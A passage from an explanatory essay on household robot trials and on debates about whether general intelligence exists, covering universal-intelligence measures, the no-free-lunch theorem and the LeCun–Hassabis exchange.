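| Left taps dripping | Tau, often under remote control | Hands, touch or the pilot's equipment |
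| Failed to tidy the toys in 60% of trials | Helix 2.5 | Partly the number of steps |

The toy task shows how much the number of steps matters. If there are 14 toys and the robot has the same independent chance p of dealing with each one, its chance of tidying them all is p¹⁴. This is 40% when p is about 94%. A robot that handles each toy correctly 94% of the time would look competent to anyone who watched it for a minute, but would fail to finish the room more than half the time.

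To finish the room 95% of the time, the same robot would have to succeed with each toy about 99.6% of the time, cutting its failure rate per toy from roughly one in sixteen to one in 270. This calculation assumes that the robot's mistakes are independent, which they probably are not, since one awkward sofa could hide several toys. Still, the need for such a low failure rate is a reason reliable housework may take much longer to achieve than a good video.

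Lack of understanding seems to explain less of robots' failure at simple chores than one might expect. Black and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the π0.5 model's next step, such as "pick up the cup". The model did slightly better when it chose the steps itself than when a human expert chose them and the model controlled the movements. If poor planning had been the main problem, the expert's help should have made a large difference.

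Tau's service provides some similar evidence. A human pilot knows that a tap shouldn't drip. If the pilot was in control when the robot left the taps dripping, the cause must be the robot's claw-like hands, limits on what the pilot could see and feel, or the pilot's own carelessness. Such a case is an informal version of the remote-control trial in the combined test.

Understanding is still a problem. These trials did little to test it, because the chores involved little searching and a person had already decided what needed doing. In the London flat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 confused cocoa with coffee even though it was directing a person with excellent hands. Newer models do better, but a robot that has to find the coffee in an unfamiliar house will meet problems that don't arise when it puts dishes in a sink.

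Memory may matter more as chores get longer. Black and colleagues say that π0.5 could use only a modest amount of context, and that more memory would help it move between rooms and remember where things are. A household robot needs memory to fetch breakfast for a grandmother upstairs and to retain what the family taught it yesterday.

### More data or better touch

Roboticists disagree about whether learning from more examples is enough to make robots like these dexterous. Figure is betting that it is. It pays people around the world to film themselves for Index, which had received more than 16 million videos by its public launch in August 2026. The company plans to spend over a billion dollars on data and computing in the following twelve months and to collect 100 times as much data.

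Figure mainly argues that more data brings predictable benefits. 爱范儿 reports that each time the company doubled the amount of video, the model's error in predicting robot movements fell by a regular amount. The researchers could use smaller experiments to forecast the error of the largest one almost exactly. A similar pattern encouraged companies to build ever larger language models, which worked very well.

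This comparison is uncertain. The experiments covered only an eightfold range of data, which is a weak basis for forecasting the effect of a hundredfold increase. A smaller error in predicting movements also doesn't guarantee a proportional rise in finished chores, because whether a robot breaks a glass, for example, may depend on a very small part of the movement.

Rodney Brooks, who built the can-collecting robot Herbert's layered design and later co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks that the missing ingredient is touch. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues roughly as follows:

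1. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch. When researchers numb a person's fingertips, even picking up a match and lighting it becomes slow and clumsy.
2. Videos of people doing chores record how their hands move, but not what their fingers feel or how hard they press.
3. Earlier successes with speech and images didn't come from data alone. Engineers had already found good ways to capture sound and pictures and prepare them for a network, and nothing comparable exists for touch.
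4. Robots that learn from video will therefore not become dexterous, however much video they get.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. HOST, which learned new tasks from a single video, had the limitation that the second describes.

The conclusion is less secure, since a robot might find other ways to do the same job. π0.7 receives camera images and joint positions but no touch data, yet it can fold shirts, peel vegetables and make espresso. A robot can also see a towel stretch or a cup begin to slip. And a company that accepted Brooks's second premise could still get both more data and better touch by collecting data from robots or gloves with touch sensors. The Edinburgh team combined AI with sensitive sensors, and its robot could pour from a kettle and respond when somebody moved the mug.

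Figure's 56% doesn't settle whether robots need a sense of touch, because a robot can squeeze toys, towels and bedding much too hard without damaging them. Brooks's argument applies best to objects such as wine glasses, stiff jar lids and taps, where the right amount of force matters and the camera may not show it. A useful experiment would train two otherwise identical robots on the same videos, add touch sensors to one, and have both wash wine glasses in homes they had never seen. If the robot without touch sensors broke no more glasses than the other, that would count against Brooks's argument.

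## The objection that intelligence is always applied to specific goals

Every robot in these trials worked towards a goal that a person had set, such as making a bed or filling a basket with toys. Some researchers think that intelligence is always applied to specific goals, and that the idea of "general" intelligence is therefore confused. They make three separate objections. The first is goal-relativity, the claim that it only makes sense to call a system intelligent with respect to some goal or set of goals. The second is that people, the usual example of general intelligence, are themselves specialists. The third is based on a machine learning theorem that no learner can be best at everything.

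### Intelligence relative to goals

Suppose a robot goes around a kitchen opening cupboards. Nobody can tell whether this is intelligent without knowing the robot's goal. The behavior makes sense if the robot is looking for coffee, but not if it is supposed to be drying the dishes.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, accept that intelligence is applied to goals. Many of the psychologists' definitions they compared tie intelligence to success, which implies a goal. They allow that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but argue that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would make no practical difference.

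An agent also needs a way to learn its goal. If its makers build the goal in, it can only have that one. Explaining the goal in words works for people, but not very well for dogs or cats. Legg and Hutter therefore use a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent always tries to get more reward, but it can be rewarded for anything. People train dogs in much the same way, using a treat the dog always wants to teach it many different tricks.

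Their score for an agent adds up how well it does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with something for the agent to observe and a reward. The goal is part of the environment, so a kitchen that rewards making coffee and the same kitchen with a reward for tidying count as two environments.
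- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in the program halves it.
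- **Υ(π)**, the sum of all these weighted results, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

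Under this measure, Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, with a small weight. A crude program that records which action has worked best in each situation, and tries a random action one time in ten, would lose every game of chess. It still scores higher than Deep Blue because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

So Legg and Hutter accommodate goal-relativity by counting a vast range of goals at once, but the result still depends on the weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are only two environments, one that rewards laundry and one that rewards cooking. In the first case, the laundry program is 2 bits long and the cooking program is 4, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. In the second case, the lengths and weights are swapped.

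| Robot | Reward for laundry | Reward for cooking | Score if laundry is simpler | Score if cooking is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.238 | 0.106 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.231 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.044 |

In the first case, robot A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/16, or about 0.238, and beats robot B. In the second case, B beats A, although neither robot has changed.

This can happen with the real measure too, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a single command for folding a towel, the laundry environment would have a very short description. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be small when highly intelligent machines are compared using simple languages, but say nobody has found an elegant solution.

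*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives an extreme case. Legg and Hutter describe AIXI, a theoretical agent, as perfect because it gets the highest possible score. But a version of AIXI that starts from badly chosen weights can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the dependence on a language could even be useful, because there are many kinds of intelligence. For example, someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could choose a language in which chess is easy to program.

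Favouring simple environments also has the odd result that, with any ordinary choice of language, an agent's housework would barely affect its universal intelligence. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the ones below that determine nearly all of an agent's score. A hundred bits is about as much as a dozen typed characters, far too little to describe a kitchen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for favouring simple environments.

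Goal-relativity therefore rules out a ranking of all agents that holds whichever goals one cares about, and any single score for intelligence depends on someone's choice of weights. Some comparisons still hold under any weights. Robot C is worse than both the others at laundry and at cooking, so it always comes last.

Goal-relativity also doesn't prevent one agent from serving many goals. People always use a bread knife on a particular loaf, but they don't need a new knife for each one. Similarly, an agent may always be pursuing some specific goal and still be able to pursue thousands of different ones, which is all that "general" has to mean.

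Bruiger's version of the objection is harder to answer. He points out that people always measure intelligence with particular tests and for particular purposes, so the result can be no more general than the tests. The tester's goal may also differ from the agent's. A cat that ignores a puzzle box may be unable to open it, or it may not want the treat inside. Differing goals are less of a problem for a household robot designed to do what people ask, but a measurement of its intelligence can still be no more general than the tests used.

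### Are people specialists?

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argue that even human intelligence isn't general. In their view, people who call it general mean one of two things. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, walking, handling objects and thinking abstractly. The other is that humans as a group can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess.

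Goldfeder and colleagues reply to the first idea that an ordinary adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. They are more sympathetic to the second, since it concerns adapting to new tasks, but they think humans adapt well only to the kinds of task that mattered in our evolution.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. If humans could specialise in anything, he should be an example of success at chess. Yet the best computers play far better than he does, and it isn't particularly hard to write a program that beats him. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it but don't notice because we use ourselves as the standard. They argue that it is circular to define generality as what humans can do and then hold up humans as the perfect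 example of it.

The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who calls humans general because they can do everything humans do. But generality is about how many tasks people can do, not how well they do each one. Carlsen loses to a chess program, but he can also learn a new board game from its rules, follow a recipe and find his way around a strange town. An adult who can't compose like Beethoven can do these things too. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports that many people in AI and neuroscience similarly reply that humans are generalists, especially compared with a calculator, even if they aren't the best at every task.

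Melanie Mitchell doubts human generality in milder terms. In her Science Friday interview, she said that humans have "very specific kinds of intelligence" that suit the environments we find ourselves in, but not everything. She thinks of intelligence as many capabilities, with different people and animals strong in different ones. This is one reason she dislikes the term AGI, which assumes that humans have something like general intelligence. But she also called ChatGPT more general than Deep Blue or the Go program AlphaGo, and said it couldn't do the range of things humans can. So a person can doubt that anything is simply "general" and still find it useful to call one system more general than another.

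Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if a definition of general intelligence covers every computable task, nobody could build what it describes, and if it covers fewer, it isn't really general. Chollet writes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which they call a contradiction in terms. But people often use "general" in a limited sense without contradiction, as when they call a shop that doesn't sell everything a general store.

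They anticipate the complaint that this is only an argument about a word, and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. Researchers who believe that humans are general may aim only to copy humans and neglect useful tasks that humans can't do. This is a good reason to be careful about goals, though a researcher could avoid the mistake without giving up the word.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to be the first to reach "superhuman adaptable intelligence", their alternative to AGI. They say one AI should fold our proteins and a different one should fold our laundry. Their example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes because its developers designed it for that one problem. They also warn that a system that learns several tasks can get worse at each if the tasks compete for space in its network.

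This slogan is in some tension with Goldfeder and colleagues' definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system that can learn any human task, and useful tasks beyond human ability, has a wider range than most definitions of AGI require. The two are compatible if what adapts is a general method of learning that produces a separate specialist for each task. They also allow that one system might match the specialists by sending each task to a different part of itself. A family with such a robot would have one machine that did all the chores, and little reason to care how it was organised inside.

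### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

This disagreement became public in December 2025, two months before Goldfeder and colleagues released their paper. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that it began on a podcast, where LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said that general intelligence does not exist. He said that people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves, and that although we seem general to ourselves, this is "simply an illusion".

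Fast Company quotes him as calling it an illusion because we are general across all the problems we can imagine, but there are many we can't imagine, so we never notice that we fail to solve them.

People can discover at least some of their blind spots. LeCun's own example is chess, which people invented and know they are bad at. People have also found out that bats navigate by echoes, although we can't do it nearly as well. There may well be problems that nobody can imagine, but they don't help us decide what to require of a machine.

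Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines". Elon Musk posted in support of Hassabis.

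A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation any other computer can. People resemble one in that someone with enough paper, patience and time could follow any program's instructions by hand, including those of a chess program that beats Carlsen.

But a laptop also has this kind of generality, apart from its limited memory, even if the only program on it plays chess. Nobody would call that laptop generally intelligent, because someone has to supply every other program. Hassabis needs the stronger claim that a brain could learn the right program from experience, which doesn't follow from its ability to execute any program it is given.

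Time also limits which problems a person can solve. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second, and a person needs a minute to work through each position on paper. One second of the program's work would take that person nearly two years without sleep. Goldfeder and colleagues argue more generally that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, a person with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

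Hassabis made a better argument, that humans invented chess in the first place, along with science and the 747, using brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, makes the same point with animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but each would die in the other's surroundings. Humans fly faster than the falcon and dive deeper than the whale in machines they designed.

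This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people adapt well only to tasks that mattered in their evolution. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that engineers combine older abilities, such as planning and using tools. That is probably true, but a specialisation that extends from making spears to designing aircraft is very broad.

The size of the "tiny sliver" of problems also depends on how one counts them. Suppose a robot has to learn which objects go in the dishwasher, and describes each object by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it's made of wood. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible descriptions. A rule assigns yes or no to each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. No person or machine could learn more than a minute fraction of these. But hardly any of them follow a pattern, and households have no use for a rule with a thousand unrelated exceptions.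 Counting every rule equally therefore reveals little about how general a useful learner is.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem relies on the same kind of equal counting. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that no algorithm outperforms any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a particular type. People often cite this as proof that no general-purpose algorithm can exist. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions of AGI that claim complete generality.

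The theorem is easy to check in a small case. A family has small, medium and large plates, and each size either goes in the dishwasher or doesn't, which makes eight possible rules. Two robots learn whether small and medium plates go in the dishwasher and have to guess about large ones. The "steady" robot guesses that large plates are like medium ones, and the "contrary" robot guesses the opposite.

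| Small | Medium | Large | Steady robot | Contrary robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |

Each robot is right about four of the eight rules. Any other strategy would also be right about four, because for every pair of answers the robot has seen, one possible rule continues with "yes" and another with "no".

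Real families favor some of the eight rules over others. Two of the rules are odd because they treat medium plates differently from both small and large ones. If no family uses those two and the other six are equally common, the steady robot is right four times out of six and the contrary robot two. The steady robot now has an advantage because its assumption, that plates of similar size belong together, is true of the families it meets.

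A uniform average over all problems describes a world in which past experience doesn't help with prediction, because every continuation is equally likely whatever has happened so far. In our world, the drawer that held the forks yesterday will probably hold them today. The 2011 paper shows that if simpler problems get more weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, some algorithms do better than others overall. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks have built-in biases that suit it. Mathematics alone can't establish this claim about the world, but the success of neural networks on such different kinds of data is good evidence for it.

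Another version of the theorem doesn't depend on averages. As *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) explains, every learner fails at some task that another learner could manage. For example, suppose a householder has read the robot's program and always wants the cup that the robot least expects. That robot will never bring the right cup, however long it practises, but a robot built to expect contrary people might do very well.

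This version holds in any world, and it rules out a machine that is best at everything. It still allows one that learns well in nearly all existing homes, because very few householders behave like that.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument, based on limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a specialist will beat it. This assumes that the system has to learn each task separately. Suppose a robot has 100 hours of training to cover ten chores. If nothing carries over between chores, each gets 10 hours. But if the robot spends 60 hours on skills that all ten need, such as grasping, and divides the other 40 equally, each chore benefits from 64 hours. Adding more chores reduces the four hours spent on each one separately, but not the 60 spent on shared skills.

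A specialist with 100 hours of folding towels might still fold them better. But π0.5 benefited from its broader training, and Zhu and colleagues' robots benefited from earlier tasks, which suggests that chores have a lot in common in practice.

### Broad intelligence without a single scale

Some ways of learning carry over to new tasks much better than others. If Anyone Builds It illustrates this with two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but she will struggle to get anywhere new. Beth can drive anywhere in town, avoid traffic at rush hour and even help to plan the streets of another town.

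Beth's advantage over Alice is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. She does better because the streets stay where they are and one map contains the answers to thousands of questions about routes. If somebody rearranged the streets at random every night, her map would be useless by morning. A household robot that learns where a family keeps things has the same kind of advantage over one that memorises the movements for each chore.

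The page similarly compares programs. Deep Blue couldn't play even simpler board games such as checkers, whereas a variant of the first successful Go algorithm broke records at chess and did very well at Atari games, though it still couldn't fetch milk from the store. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and the page recommends asking how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. But according to the page, there is no mature theory of generality, and no way to measure the range of challenges precisely enough for a formal definition.

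Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that a single scale could ever measure intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no list or weighting of them is uniquely correct. One reasonable method might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another that is about equally reasonable would give a very different figure. The example of the robots that do laundry and cooking has the same problem on a smaller scale.

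They stress that people are limited too. Almost all our plans would quickly fail in the deep sea, in the middle of the sky or in the centre of a star. We also can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. This fits the argument about the falcon and the whale, since people who visit the deep sea have to take air and warmth with them. Human intelligence lets us function in more places, but we still have to keep our immediate surroundings much as we need them.

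One could object that human abilities form something like a single scale, because people who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that such correlations hold at best within one species. A language model can score above the human average on an IQ test without having the other abilities that usually go with such a score in a person. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and surprisingly bad at others. If so, it would be a mistake to infer broad ability from one impressive result, or to deny it because of one ridiculous failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 confused cocoa with coffee, but this wouldn't show that it lacked general intelligence, just as being fooled by optical illusions doesn't show that people lack it.

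Pei Wang, who designs AI systems, reaches a similar position by considering how intelligence is measured. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) points out that we can sometimes compare two things in a group even if we can't rank them all. Robot C is worse than A and B at both chores, so it ranks below them, but A and B can't be ranked against each other until somebody decides how much each chore matters.

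For Chilson and Schwitzgebel, then, general intelligence isn't something a system simply has or lacks. A definition of AGI with a pass mark has to draw a line somewhere in a range that has no natural break. The line can still be useful. Driving ability has many parts and comes in degrees, but most people find it helpful to know who has passed a driving test.

### Who chose the chores?

The household test is open to all three objections. People chose the chores from those that people need done and can do, and the homes are built for human bodies. Wang says that any selection of test problems inevitably biases the results, so a test can contribute evidence but can never be conclusive. He calls it "totally pointless" to use human problems to test the intelligence of robots whose sensors and limbs are completely different from ours.

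That is too strong if the robot is meant to work for people. A family that wants a robot to make breakfast has good reason to test whether it can. But Wang is right that failing this test would show little about the robot's intelligence in other respects. A machine built to repair cables on the sea floor might learn new repairs very quickly but be very bad at using a toaster.

The combined test reduces the bias by letting each householder pick the chores on the day, so the goals come from many people rather than from the robot's makers or one researcher. The goals are still all household ones, and if all 20 homes were in San Francisco, the appliances and the residents' habits might also be much the same.

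Teaching the robot new goals partly answers the objection. One could fairly say that a robot's intelligence was tied to specific goals if it could do only the chores its makers had in mind, but not if a stranger could give it a goal they had never considered. Rosie learned a new goal on a small scale when one sentence taught it that "discard" means getting an object into the garbage. Legg and Hutter used rewards because they couldn't assume that an agent understands language, but people can tell a household robot what they want, which makes it much easier to give it a new goal every few minutes.

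A critic could reply that such a robot still has just one goal, which is to do as it's told. This is true in a narrow sense, but the goal is so flexible that it hardly limits what the robot does. If having one such goal made an intelligence specialised, a person who wanted only to be helpful would be a specialist too, however many ways they found to help.

A more serious limit is that a robot can learn only goals that it can recognise and act on. A family can't teach it to throw out milk that smells sour if it has no sense of smell. Its assumptions about homes also limit it. A robot that expects plates to be in the kitchen will learn quickly in most homes, but it may search for a long time in a flat where they are kept in the wardrobe. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that an assumption that helps the robot in some homes will make it perform worse in homes where the assumption is false.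 Testers could measure how much worse by including a few strange homes and a few arbitrary rules, such as Ai and colleagues' instruction to put the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the bin for dishes.

The point that people are specialists mainly affects how to describe a success. A robot that learned whatever 20 families taught it would have shown that it can learn a wide range of household tasks, but not that it can learn every task a person can, let alone every possible task. Goldfeder and colleagues would prefer to call it adaptable, and they cite the coffee test to illustrate how well human intelligence adapts to unfamiliar places.

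To support a broader claim, a tester would have to take the robot out of the house. The robot could spend a morning learning to prune fruit trees from a gardener and an afternoon learning to sort parcels in a warehouse. If it needed about as little teaching there as it had in the kitchen, its range would clearly extend beyond housework. If it had to start again from nothing, it would still be a very good housekeeper, but what it had learned about homes would not have made it much better at learning other kinds of work.
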